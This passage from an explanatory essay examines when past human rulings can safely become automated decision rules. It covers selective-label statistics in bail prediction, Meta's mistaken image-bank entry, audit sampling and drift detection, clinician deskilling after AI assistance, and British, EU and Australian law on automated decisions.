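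Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those released (15%) miss a court date. From the records alone, we can tell only that if all 1,000 had been released, the rate would have been between 10.5%, if none of the other 300 missed court, and 40.5%, if all of them did.

### What the judge saw and the file left out

Comparing people with similar files can fill in the missing outcomes only if judges had no other useful information about them. Otherwise, a program can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have returned to court just because released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record nearly always did.

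A judge might see 100 defendants whose files look identical. Sixty have relatives in the courtroom who promise to bring them back, so the judge releases them, and six miss their court date. The judge jails the other 40, of whom 16 would have missed theirs. A program that has only the files and the outcomes for the 60 estimates a 10% risk for everyone. If a rule then releases the other 40, the program's estimate implies that four will miss court, but 16 will.

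*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a program that is supposed to predict an outcome for anyone with a given file, but has learned to predict it only for those with that file whom a human decided to give a chance.

Unrecorded facts don't always help judges, though. A judge may respond to a defendant's clothes, or be in a bad mood. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions in New York City with a program's. In simulations, the program reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

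The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions from the files. The model did better than the judges, which suggests that much of what they added to the file was noise. This is good evidence for codifying, since a rule copied from rulings can beat the people who made them if it averages out their lapses. But the study had a very large number of decisions and a measurable outcome, and the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes before they could compare the model with the judges, so a refund desk can't assume that what its arbiters learn by telephone is noise.

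### Ways to fill in the missing outcomes

One remedy uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges more or less at random:

| | Released | Missed court | Jailed, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 | 10 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 | 30 |

The method, known as contraction, starts with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known. A program ranks them by risk and hypothetically jails the 20 riskiest, leaving 70, as many as the strict judge released. If nine of those 20 had missed court, that leaves nine who did among the remaining 70, compared with 12 among the strict judge's 70. The program would have done better at the same release rate. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), researchers used this approach to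 show that algorithms could outperform some judges.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges received similar defendants and were about equally good at using information that was not in the files. The second condition matters because the program benefits from the lenient judge's decision to jail ten people, which may have rested on such information. The comparison does not test a rule that would release any of those ten.

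The same table can narrow the range of possible failure rates without a prediction program. The strict judge's cases put the rate for all defendants between 12% and 42%, and the lenient judge's cases put it between 18% and 28%. If defendants were assigned to the judges at random and the groups are large enough to ignore chance, both ranges describe the same population, so the narrower one applies. Such ranges reflect what the data leave unknown, but they can be too wide to settle a policy.

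Economists use random assignment in a related way, as an "instrument", which is something that affects the outcome only by changing who gets released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* uses this framework to analyse when decisions by different people contain enough information to learn from. The assumption that there is no other effect fails if, for example, lenient judges also order text-message reminders, because their defendants would then return to court more often for a reason other than release.

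A simpler approach gives more weight to rare cases. If judges release one in four defendants of a certain type, each released defendant can count as four. This assumes that the released and jailed defendants of that type differ only by chance. Every type must also have a reasonable chance of release, because if judges always jail people with a certain record, there is nobody to give extra weight to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that this often happens when experts choose whom to reject, because they are trying to predict the same outcome that the program needs.

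When many experts consistently reject a type of case, researchers have proposed assuming that the rejected cases would have turned out badly. In the example, that would mean assuming that all ten people jailed by the lenient judge would have missed court, which gives an overall rate of 28%, the top of the range. This is sensible if the experts agree because the danger is obvious. But it also treats any prejudice they share as evidence of danger, and a rule trained on the result will keep such people in jail, so no one will see whether they would have come to court.

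*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that all methods of filling in such outcomes depend on assumptions nobody can verify. A researcher can at least apply several methods and see whether they favour the same rule. If they favour different rules, the data do not show which rule is better.

The most direct remedy is to make the other decision occasionally and see what happens. The refund desk could pay a random one in ten of the claims it would normally refuse, then check which customers came back with further doubtful claims. At £6 a claim, that costs very little, although a desk with two refusals a month would need years to learn much. A court can't so easily experiment on defendants and the public, and generally the evidence needed to trust a rule is harder to collect when the stakes are higher.

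### Comparing the conditions before codifying

Before copying past rulings, an organisation can write down how people made them and how the rule will decide. For Robodebt, the comparison would have looked like this:

| Condition | Officers before Robodebt | Robodebt's online system |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The file, the recipient's explanation and detailed pay records | Tax data, averaged where the recipient supplied nothing better |
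| Question | Was this person overpaid, and by how much? | Has this person disproved the calculated debt? |
| Caseload | About 20,000 high-risk mismatches a year | About 783,000 reviews planned for 2016–17 |
| Stakes | A mistake usually affected one person | The same mistake affected hundreds of thousands |
| Time | Annual reviews, with an officer to make inquiries | Debts up to five years old, with little or no officer time |
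| Right of reply | A conversation before any debt | A web form, and a debt for anyone who didn't answer |

Every row changed, and most of the changes made errors more likely or harder to correct. The department could have seen this in 2015 without any statistics.

A rule can sometimes still work despite such a difference. The refund desk's manager may find that arbiters phone the courier for one claim in 20. The shop could automate the check of the courier's records, or it could leave any claim with an odd delivery date to the arbiters. If refused customers could previously argue with the person who had read their claim, the shop can give them a way to reach someone who can overturn the automatic decision.

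The manager can also measure how much the missing information matters. Two arbiters who have not seen the claims before would rule on the same random sample. One would have everything the desk normally has, and the other would have only the facts available to the rule. The arbiter with fewer facts may answer "can't tell". Some disagreement will reflect the arbiters' own habits, so they should swap roles halfway. If the arbiter with fewer facts often can't tell, or often rules differently, the old approvals depended on information that the rule will not have.

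## Auditing, correcting and withdrawing a rule in use

Even a rule based on careful, well-informed rulings can contain a mistake or go out of date. While arbiters decide the cases, one of them may rule differently and expose the problem. Once the rule is applied automatically, its log looks consistent whether the answers are right or wrong.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had this problem with its image banks. When human reviewers decide that an image breaks Meta's rules, they can add its digital fingerprint to a bank. Software then finds matching images and, depending on the bank's settings, deletes them or covers them with a warning. It can also search existing posts. Each entry is a stored decision, like a resolution recorded by Git, but it can affect any user who posts the same image.

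### How a mistaken entry survived 210 reversals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. The cartoon broke none of Meta's rules, but sixteen months later Meta's software deleted the post because it matched an entry in an image bank for criminal organisations.

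The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains how the mistake lasted. The Board is an outside body whose decisions on individual posts bind Meta. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this kind, but the cartoon got in anyway. Reviewers who later saw the cartoon on appeal misjudged it about 2% of the time. If the two original reviewers had each independently had that chance of error, both would have been wrong on about one in 1,850 such images. That is rare, but a large platform reviews many images, and two people can easily misread a picture in the same way.

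From then on, the software deleted copies without anyone looking at them. Meta did not allow the Board to publish how many. Of the users who lost a post, 215 appealed, and in 210 cases a reviewer decided that the cartoon was allowed. Those rulings applied only to the individual posts and left the image in the bank, so the software could go on deleting other copies.

When the Colombian user appealed, Meta upheld the deletion, but as incitement to violence rather than under its policy on dangerous organisations. The cartoon was in a bank for criminal organisations, though Meta had now given a different reason for removing it. A log that recorded only "appeal refused" would have omitted this warning sign.

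Meta also had an alarm for bank entries with many successful appeals, which alerted an engineering team at about the time the software deleted the Colombian user's post. A month later, nobody had reviewed the entry, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging it. Managers could not have spotted the problem in overall accuracy figures either, because Meta usually assessed banks one at a time and had no figure for a whole policy. Meta removed the image from the bank only after the Board took the case, then restored the remaining posts and cancelled the related penalties on users' accounts.

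### What Meta changed

The Board recommended that Meta reassess bank entries that draw many appeals if a high share of those appeals succeed. It also recommended that Meta limit the time between flagging an entry and removing it, and publish how often it banks images by mistake, with separate figures for each policy. Meta was free to reject all three recommendations.

Meta accepted the first two in part. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* says that some teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals if they make up a reasonable share of all appeals against it. For some established banks, staff removed entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Reviewers could also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from deletion. But no single team ran all the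 banks, so Meta could not introduce one solution for all of them.

It declined to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for one part of the system would mislead people because a later stage may correct an earlier mistake. Appeals did correct 210 of the deletions, which partly supports this argument. But appeals don't help users who never file one, and the later stages failed to correct the bank.

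In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta describes a stronger safeguard. When an entry produces an unusually high number of matches, the system pauses enforcement so that staff can review the entry. If they miss their deadline, the pause becomes permanent, so an ignored alert no longer leaves deletions running as it did in 2022. But a harmful image can also spread quickly, and a slow review would then end automatic enforcement against it. An alarm based on volume can also miss a mistaken entry that matches only a few posts.

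Meta shared its review standards with the Board confidentially, so the public doesn't know the deadline or how many matches trigger a pause. The report marks the recommendation on time limits as complete, although Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table updated in June 2026, still lists it as in progress. The table marks the recommendation on appeals as complete and the one on publishing error rates as declined.

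An alarm also can't replace a periodic review. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) concerns Meta's three lists of symbols associated with banned groups. Some of the symbols, such as an old Germanic rune, also have innocent uses. Meta had not completed a systematic audit of two of the lists. The Board asked for regular audits and an alarm for symbols that cause many wrongful removals. Meta replied in *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) that the existing alarm already covered symbols stored in image banks, and that it would consider whether audits were feasible, which it was still doing at the end of the year. Human reviewers also apply the lists, and an alarm on the banks would not catch their mistakes.

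### How many decisions to audit

An audit finds errors that nobody has complained about. As with past rulings, if a rule gets 5% of its cases wrong, a random sample needs 59 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. The refund desk audits 12 claims a month, so checking 59 would take five months. By then the rule would have decided about 600 claims and got 30 wrong, which would cost £1,200 at £40 per error.

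Auditing those 59 cases costs £236, at £4 each, whether the desk spreads them over five months or audits every claim for the first two weeks. It is better to audit heavily just after the rule goes live, when nobody knows how it will perform, and then continue at a lower rate to catch later changes.

These figures assume that auditors notice every error. If they notice only half, the desk needs 119 audits, which would take ten months. The manager should hide the rule's answer from the auditors, as in a shadow run. Occasionally planting a claim with a known error will show what share of errors they notice.

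A single error is also weak grounds for withdrawing the rule. If the error rate is still the 1.7% that the manager accepted at the start, 59 audits have a 63% chance of finding at least one error. The manager needs to decide in advance how many errors would justify withdrawal.

Auditors can also choose between sampling entries and sampling decisions, and the choice affects which mistakes they find. Suppose an image bank has 1,000 entries and one mistaken entry causes a fifth of all deletions. A random sample of 20 entries has a 2% chance of including that entry, while a random sample of 20 deletions has a 99% chance of including at least one that the entry caused. Sampling decisions is therefore the quickest way to find mistakes that affect many people. Sampling entries gives rarely used ones a chance of review too.

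### What appeals miss

Appeals take less staff work than audits because the people affected look for the mistakes. But they reveal only mistakes that someone has a reason to contest, so the refund desk's rule for late deliveries will produce no useful appeals.

The shop's other rule, which refuses claims for parcels that the courier has marked as delivered, will produce some. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims and 50 of the refusals are wrong. A fifth of the wrongly refused customers appeal, along with 2% of the others, and staff decide every appeal correctly:

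successful appeals = 0.20 × 50 = 10

unsuccessful appeals = 0.02 × 950 = 19

reversal rate = 10 / 29 ≈ 34%

The reversal rate is about seven times the rule's error rate of 5%, because customers with a good case are more likely to appeal. The other 40 wrongly refused customers get nothing. They may have misunderstood the message, as many people did with their Robodebt letters, or decided the parcel wasn't worth arguing over.

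If the shop makes the appeal form harder to find and both groups appeal half as often, the reversal rate is still 34%, but the shop corrects only five mistakes. Fewer appeals can therefore mean that the rule has improved or that customers have given up. To find out which, staff can audit a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

A successful appeal should also help people who did not appeal. If one customer proves that the courier marked a whole van's parcels as delivered before they arrived, staff can search the log for everyone else on that route. The system must therefore record which version of the rule decided each claim and which facts it used.

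### A reversal rate that suspends the rule

A few successful appeals can justify pausing a stored answer such as a bank entry. Unless the text around the picture matters, every copy should get the same answer, so a reversal is evidence about all of them. Suppose that 20% of appeals against correct entries succeed by mistake, and that Meta pauses an entry if at least four of its first five appeals succeed. A correct entry would then have a 0.7% chance of being paused, while an entry like the cartoon's, with a 98% reversal rate, would have a 99.6% chance. Meta could have paused the cartoon's entry after five appeals instead of deciding 215.

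This test would still pause about 67 correct entries in a bank of 10,000 if each received five appeals. That is acceptable if a pause only means someone looks at the image again. Just as waiting for a streak makes a poor rule look good, repeating the test on every later group of five would cause more false alarms.

The refund shop needs a larger sample because its claims differ from one another. If the share of wrong refusals rises from 5% to 20% and customers appeal as before, the share of appeals that succeed rises from 34% to 71%. The manager could suspend the rule if at least 11 of 20 appeals succeed. This would happen about 5% of the time at the old error rate and about 97% of the time at the new one. With 120 refusals a month, collecting 20 appeals would take three months even at the higher error rate, so a small shop cannot rely on appeals alone.

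### Detecting drift with a running total

Audit results from a single month are too few to reveal drift, but an average over the whole life of the rule reacts slowly because it includes all the good months before the change. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a running total that quality-control engineers use to avoid both problems. It adds up recent errors and lets them fade if no more appear:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

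Here x_t is the number of errors that auditors find in month t, and k is an allowance for the errors expected from an acceptable rule. The total never falls below zero, so a long period with few errors can't offset the errors from a later problem.

At an error rate of 1.7%, the refund desk's 12 monthly audits should find 0.2 errors on average. At 10% they should find 1.2. The manager chooses an allowance between the two, 0.5, and decides to suspend the rule when the total reaches 2:

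| Month | Errors in 12 audits | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 (suspend) |

If the error rate stays at 1.7%, this alarm sounds by mistake about once in 11 years. It takes three and a half months on average to detect a jump to 10%, and about ten months to detect a rise to 5%. Suspending the rule after any month with two errors would be slightly faster, but it would give a false alarm about every five years. Lowering the limit on the running total also speeds up detection but causes more false alarms, while more audits can speed it up without doing so.

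The desk can watch for some warning signs without auditing any cases. If late-delivery claims rise from 120 to 200 a month while the number of parcels stays the same, customers may have learned that the shop pays automatically, or the courier may have had a bad month. Either way, the cases have changed, and the manager should audit more of them until the cause is clear.

### Expiry dates, return conditions and an owner

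Audits and alarms help only if somebody acts on them, but an expiry date ends a rule unless a person renews it. This addresses the problem found in SigmaHQ's security rules, where maintainers added exceptions far more often than they removed them. Meta uses something similar for a list of accounts whose posts receive an extra check before removal. The Board had asked Meta to review every account on such lists at least once a year. If Meta had often penalised an account by mistake, software now sends it for reassessment before its place on the list expires.

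The expiry date should leave enough time to collect evidence. At 12 audits a month, the refund desk needs about five months to complete 59, so a rule that expired after two months would come up for renewal with only 24 audits to judge it by. Six months would be reasonable. Renewal can become a habit too, so the owner should have to record the audit results and read the errors before renewing.

The rule also needs a fallback in case nobody renews it. At the refund desk, claims can go back to the arbiters, who would need about 80 minutes a month to rule on all 120 at 40 seconds each. A larger organisation may have reassigned its arbiters and have nobody to take the cases. The fallback matters most when a delay does harm, for example if a welfare office stopped payments whenever a rule expired. Under the Texas gold card law, doctors keep their exemption until the insurer completes a review.

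Other conditions can send individual cases to a person while the rule stays in force. The refund desk could refer a claim when the courier's records are missing, the amount is unusually large or the customer asks for a person. It could also set a daily limit. If automatic refunds average four a day, chance alone would produce 12 or more in a day about once in three years. A courier strike could produce that many at any time, and would be a good reason for someone to look at the claims.

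The rule's owner should be a named person who can suspend it without anyone else's approval, has a deadline for responding to alarms, and has a deputy. Meta's alert about the cartoon reached a team, but the Board could not tell whether it reached anyone who could decide what to do. If the shop judges the refund manager, an obvious owner, only on staff time saved, each suspension will look like a failure, so someone else should choose the audit sample and see the results.

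### Arbiters out of practice

All these controls depend on people who can still judge the cases. If the refund rule decides 114 of 120 claims a month, and staff audit a tenth of those and decide the other six themselves, they see about 17 claims a month. Ten arbiters would handle fewer than two each. The claims the rule leaves to them are the unusual ones, which are harder to judge if they have forgotten what an ordinary claim looks like.

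Some evidence on lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on.

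The share of unassisted examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the patients in the two periods were alike, doctors missed adenomas in about 39 people in whom they would previously have found one. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

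But the patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. They could not adjust for everything, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

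The study also had no comparison group of centres that did not adopt AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that the doctors may have been rushed or tired, because the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. According to the press release on Scimex, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of later examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before AI was introduced. Loss of skill could explain this if AI only partly compensated for it, but so could a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas.

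In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted that performance had changed but did not see this as a reason to abandon AI. They called the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the tool does well and attend more to other parts of the examination. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommended regular practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried, and cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when AI was on, which suggests that doctors were waiting for its marks instead of searching.

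Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for well-designed trials. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examined the question in a prospective trial of doctors with different levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on other colonoscopy research, argues that doctors may learn from the AI rather than lose skill.

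Arbiters are only loosely comparable to the endoscopists, who still performed every examination. An arbiter doesn't see the cases a rule decides, which could make the loss of practice worse, but judging a refund is much easier to relearn than searching a bowel for small growths.

The refund desk can guard against it with little effort. It could share the audits among all the arbiters, so that everyone keeps seeing ordinary claims. It could also switch the rule off on one randomly chosen working day each month and let the arbiters decide that day's claims. This would take them about four minutes a month and produce about six fresh rulings.

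## Legal limits on replacing discretion with a rule

Even an accurate, inexpensive rule can be unlawful. When a statute gives a public body a choice, British courts expect someone at that body to keep making that choice, no matter how often past rulings have agreed. European Union law also restricts some fully automated decisions by both public bodies and private firms.

### A policy that allows for exceptions

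Lawyers say that a public body "fetters its discretion" when it follows a policy so rigidly that it no longer makes the choice a statute gave it. The leading British case is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). The Board of Trade, a ministry, could make grants to businesses for new equipment, but its policy was to pay nothing towards any item costing less than £25. The British Oxygen Company had spent more than £4 million in three years on gas cylinders, at about £20 each. At the standard grant rate of 20%, the policy could have cost the company some £800,000.

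The company argued that the Board could not bind itself with a rule. Lord Reid replied that an authority facing "a multitude of similar applications" will almost certainly develop a policy precise enough to be called a rule. He saw nothing wrong with that if the authority would still listen to "anyone with something new to say", whether in writing or in person. The Board's officials had considered the company's arguments carefully, so the policy was lawful.

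Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result but thought it "somewhat pointless" for officials to consider applications that their policy was bound to defeat. Applicants could instead ask the Board to change the policy. His view makes sense if the policy depends on one undisputed fact, such as a price. It is less convincing if the applicant has a problem that nobody foresaw, because rewriting a policy for everyone is a clumsy way to deal with one unusual case.

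*Hippolyte, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2025) shows how officials can read an application and still fail to consider an exception. Jeanell Hippolyte applied to stay in the UK permanently under the Windrush Scheme, which helps long-settled Commonwealth citizens and some of their children. The scheme required applicants to have lived in the country continuously, and she had not. When her lawyers asked for an exception, the Home Office answered that discretion was not appropriate because she had not met the mandatory requirements. But people need an exception only when they fail a requirement, and the Court of Appeal held that the Home Office had not exercised its discretion at all.

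The Home Office also argued that she had used the wrong form. Lord Justice Singh rejected this argument as well, because a policy on how to ask for an exception can itself be too rigid. For example, a body that accepted only online requests would shut out people without internet access.

A lower court had agreed that the Home Office acted unlawfully but gave Hippolyte no remedy, because it thought officials would very probably have refused her anyway. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision and warned judges against guessing how officials would have used a discretion they never exercised. A public body could therefore show that its rule matches 98% of careful rulings and still lose in court, because applicants are entitled to have someone consider their case.

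Parliament can authorise stricter rules. Britain's Immigration Rules go before Parliament, which can reject them, and courts let officials apply the rules' mandatory terms as written. The Home Secretary still has a separate power to make exceptions and must be willing to consider using it.

### Automatic rules with no exit

Courts look at what officials do more than at how a policy is worded. A policy written in absolute terms is lawful if officials are willing to depart from it in practice. But a program can't depart from its rule unless someone has built in a way to do so.

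Suppose a council has a statutory power to give hardship grants, and its staff have refused all 400 past applicants with more than £1,000 in savings. By the method used for the refund desk, the true exception rate is probably below 0.75%, so the council automates the refusal. This is probably lawful if the refusal letter tells applicants how to reach an official who can still award the grant. If the letter only lets them correct the savings figure, an applicant who has set the money aside for a child's funeral cannot explain this to anyone able to make an exception.

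A review that only runs the program again gives people no way out of the rule. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes automated assessments by the Australian government in which even a tribunal can only order a new assessment, which the system again decides. In Britain, a public body would struggle to defend such an arrangement unless Parliament had authorised it.

In *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, raises the prior question of whether the body has the legal power to decide by machine. He points out that a minister's power generally extends to officials in the department, but nobody can assume that it extends to software. Where a statute gives a person discretion, he thinks that a system without that person's oversight may be unlawful and that AI might have to be limited to flagging cases for attention.

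He suggests that automation could be lawful if a person has the authority and competence to change the answer, has considered all the relevant data and exercises real oversight. An arbiter who approves a case in three seconds would not meet these conditions. The suggestion comes from a lecture, so it isn't binding.

Capsticks' *Discretion restated* (2026), a law firm's note on *Hippolyte*, warns that automation could make this kind of failure more common. It also advises public bodies not to write that a discretion "does not apply" unless Parliament has expressly excluded it. The templates for many automatic refusal letters could contain this mistake.

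### Article 22 and the SCHUFA credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, directly restricts automated decisions. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on that person. The preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application, whereas a decision about a £6 refund would rarely have effects that serious.

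Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

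The EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted these conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the company described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

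The court held that producing the score was itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused the loan when a consumer's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

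Under the judgment, SCHUFA can still produce such credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions applies, and the German court seriously doubted that German law provided one. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, stresses that the result depended on the finding about how banks used the score. If lenders had treated it as one consideration among many, the result might have been different.

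### Rules that a person merely confirms

Suppose a bank turns its loan officers' past refusals into a rule. A program that applies the rule recommends refusing an applicant, and an officer clicks "confirm". Article 22 is about how the bank decides the present applicant's case, so it doesn't help the bank that people made the original rulings. If officers nearly always follow the program, its recommendation probably already counts as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA.

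The two cases differ because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and part of the court's reasoning was that neither would have to explain the score. A bank that wrote its own rule can explain it. But the argument about heavy reliance still applies, and if the officer adds nothing, the bank's final decision arguably rests solely on automated processing anyway.

We can't tell from a high confirmation rate whether the officer adds anything, just as we couldn't with the refund desk's approvals. Careful and careless officers may both follow the program in "almost all cases", and the court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. The bank would have a better defence if it could show that officers see facts the program lacks, have time to read them, and catch planted mistakes.

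Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One of them would confirm that a company can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed the first draft from the Council, which represents national governments, because it appeared to drop the change to Article 22. In June 2026, two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

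Governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), so the existing Article 22 still applies. KIberblick also reports that the Council wants to let companies use personal data to develop and run AI without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". That could make it easier to train a classifier on old rulings, but a company would still have to comply with Article 22 when using it to decide new cases.

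### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

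Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but for most uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The company that builds the system must make oversight possible, and under Article 26 the organisation that uses it must assign the work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people may not use that authority. Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous command, but 86% approved it.

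According to its preamble, the Act does not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. It would therefore not cover a bank's table of lending conditions, but it would cover a classifier trained on loan officers' rulings. Replacing the classifier with a table could avoid Article 14 but not Article 22, which also covers simple programs.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A bank that automates loan decisions must already comply with Article 22, but Article 14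 will not apply until December 2027.

### Australian reform since the Robodebt inquiry

The Royal Commission that condemned Robodebt in 2023 recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted all 56 of its recommendations, at least in principle. But it promised only to consider legislation and an auditing agency, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

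The government then consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework for federal agencies (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill that September. The bill would carry out both recommendations and make transparency, human oversight and rights of review mandatory (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*). A news article posted by Chaney (2026) predicts that the government won't support the bill because the government is preparing its own safeguards.

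There is no general framework for automation, so Parliament considers it one bill at a time. Senate committees check whether a proposed system could fetter discretion by applying fixed criteria inflexibly, according to guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), which drafts federal legislation. The Office's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) adds that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. A department therefore can't automate such a decision on its own, but the law authorising the system may still not provide a way to depart from the automated rule.

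A 2026 bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme (NDIS) would permit automation even where a decision involves discretion or an evaluative judgement, according to a description quoted in Feedbagel's news digest *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions*. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, called it "baffling" to allow this in such a sensitive area with so few safeguards. They want the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate and to provide effective oversight and review.

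### Fewer limits on private firms

The rule against fettering comes from public law. It protects discretion that Parliament has given to a particular body, so it doesn't apply to a shop. If a shop's refund desk decides never to make exceptions, a customer cannot challenge the policy as a fetter. The shop must still honour its contracts and obey consumer and discrimination law, so it can't use an automatic rule to refuse refunds it legally owes.

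Public bodies have more duties than private firms partly because people often can't go elsewhere, as when they apply for a disability benefit. A private firm's customers can usually switch to a competitor, but switching helps less when every bank buys its scores from the same company. That is one reason to apply Article 22 to private firms as well.

Some laws only require firms to disclose their use of automated decisions. From December 10, 2026, companies in Australia must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions their computer programs make and the kinds of personal information used, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Disclosure helps people discover that a program made a decision, but it doesn't let them argue their case to a person.

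### Individual hearings or equal treatment

Lord Sales sets out the case for automation as well as against it. Programs can decide faster and at lower cost, which helps people waiting for an answer. They can also apply the same criteria to everyone, while an immigration or welfare official could never check each decision against all previous ones. British courts increasingly value consistency, and sometimes hold that applicants have a right to have their cases decided under the policy a public body has adopted.

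A program may ignore a relevant fact because nobody anticipated it. Predictions based on past behaviour can also treat people as if they can't change. Lord Sales adds that being heard by another person is valuable in itself, even if it doesn't change the result. A faster system can't provide that, but a rushed interview with an official who has already decided may not either.

The two sides conflict less if people can request an exception without the body having to review every case. Suppose a public body makes 10,000 decisions a month and each human ruling costs £4. Reviewing every case costs £40,000 a month. If 3% of applicants request an exception and each request takes £30 of an official's time, handling the requests costs £9,000, so the body keeps more than three-quarters of the saving.

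The harder objection to allowing exceptions is that they go to people who know how to ask. Hippolyte had lawyers, while many Robodebt recipients didn't understand their letters. Two applicants with the same problem may get different answers because only one wrote back. Ending exceptions would treat them equally but give both the wrong answer. A better remedy is to extend each exception to earlier applicants in the same position, as the refund desk can after a successful appeal, and to add it to the rule if the reason recurs.
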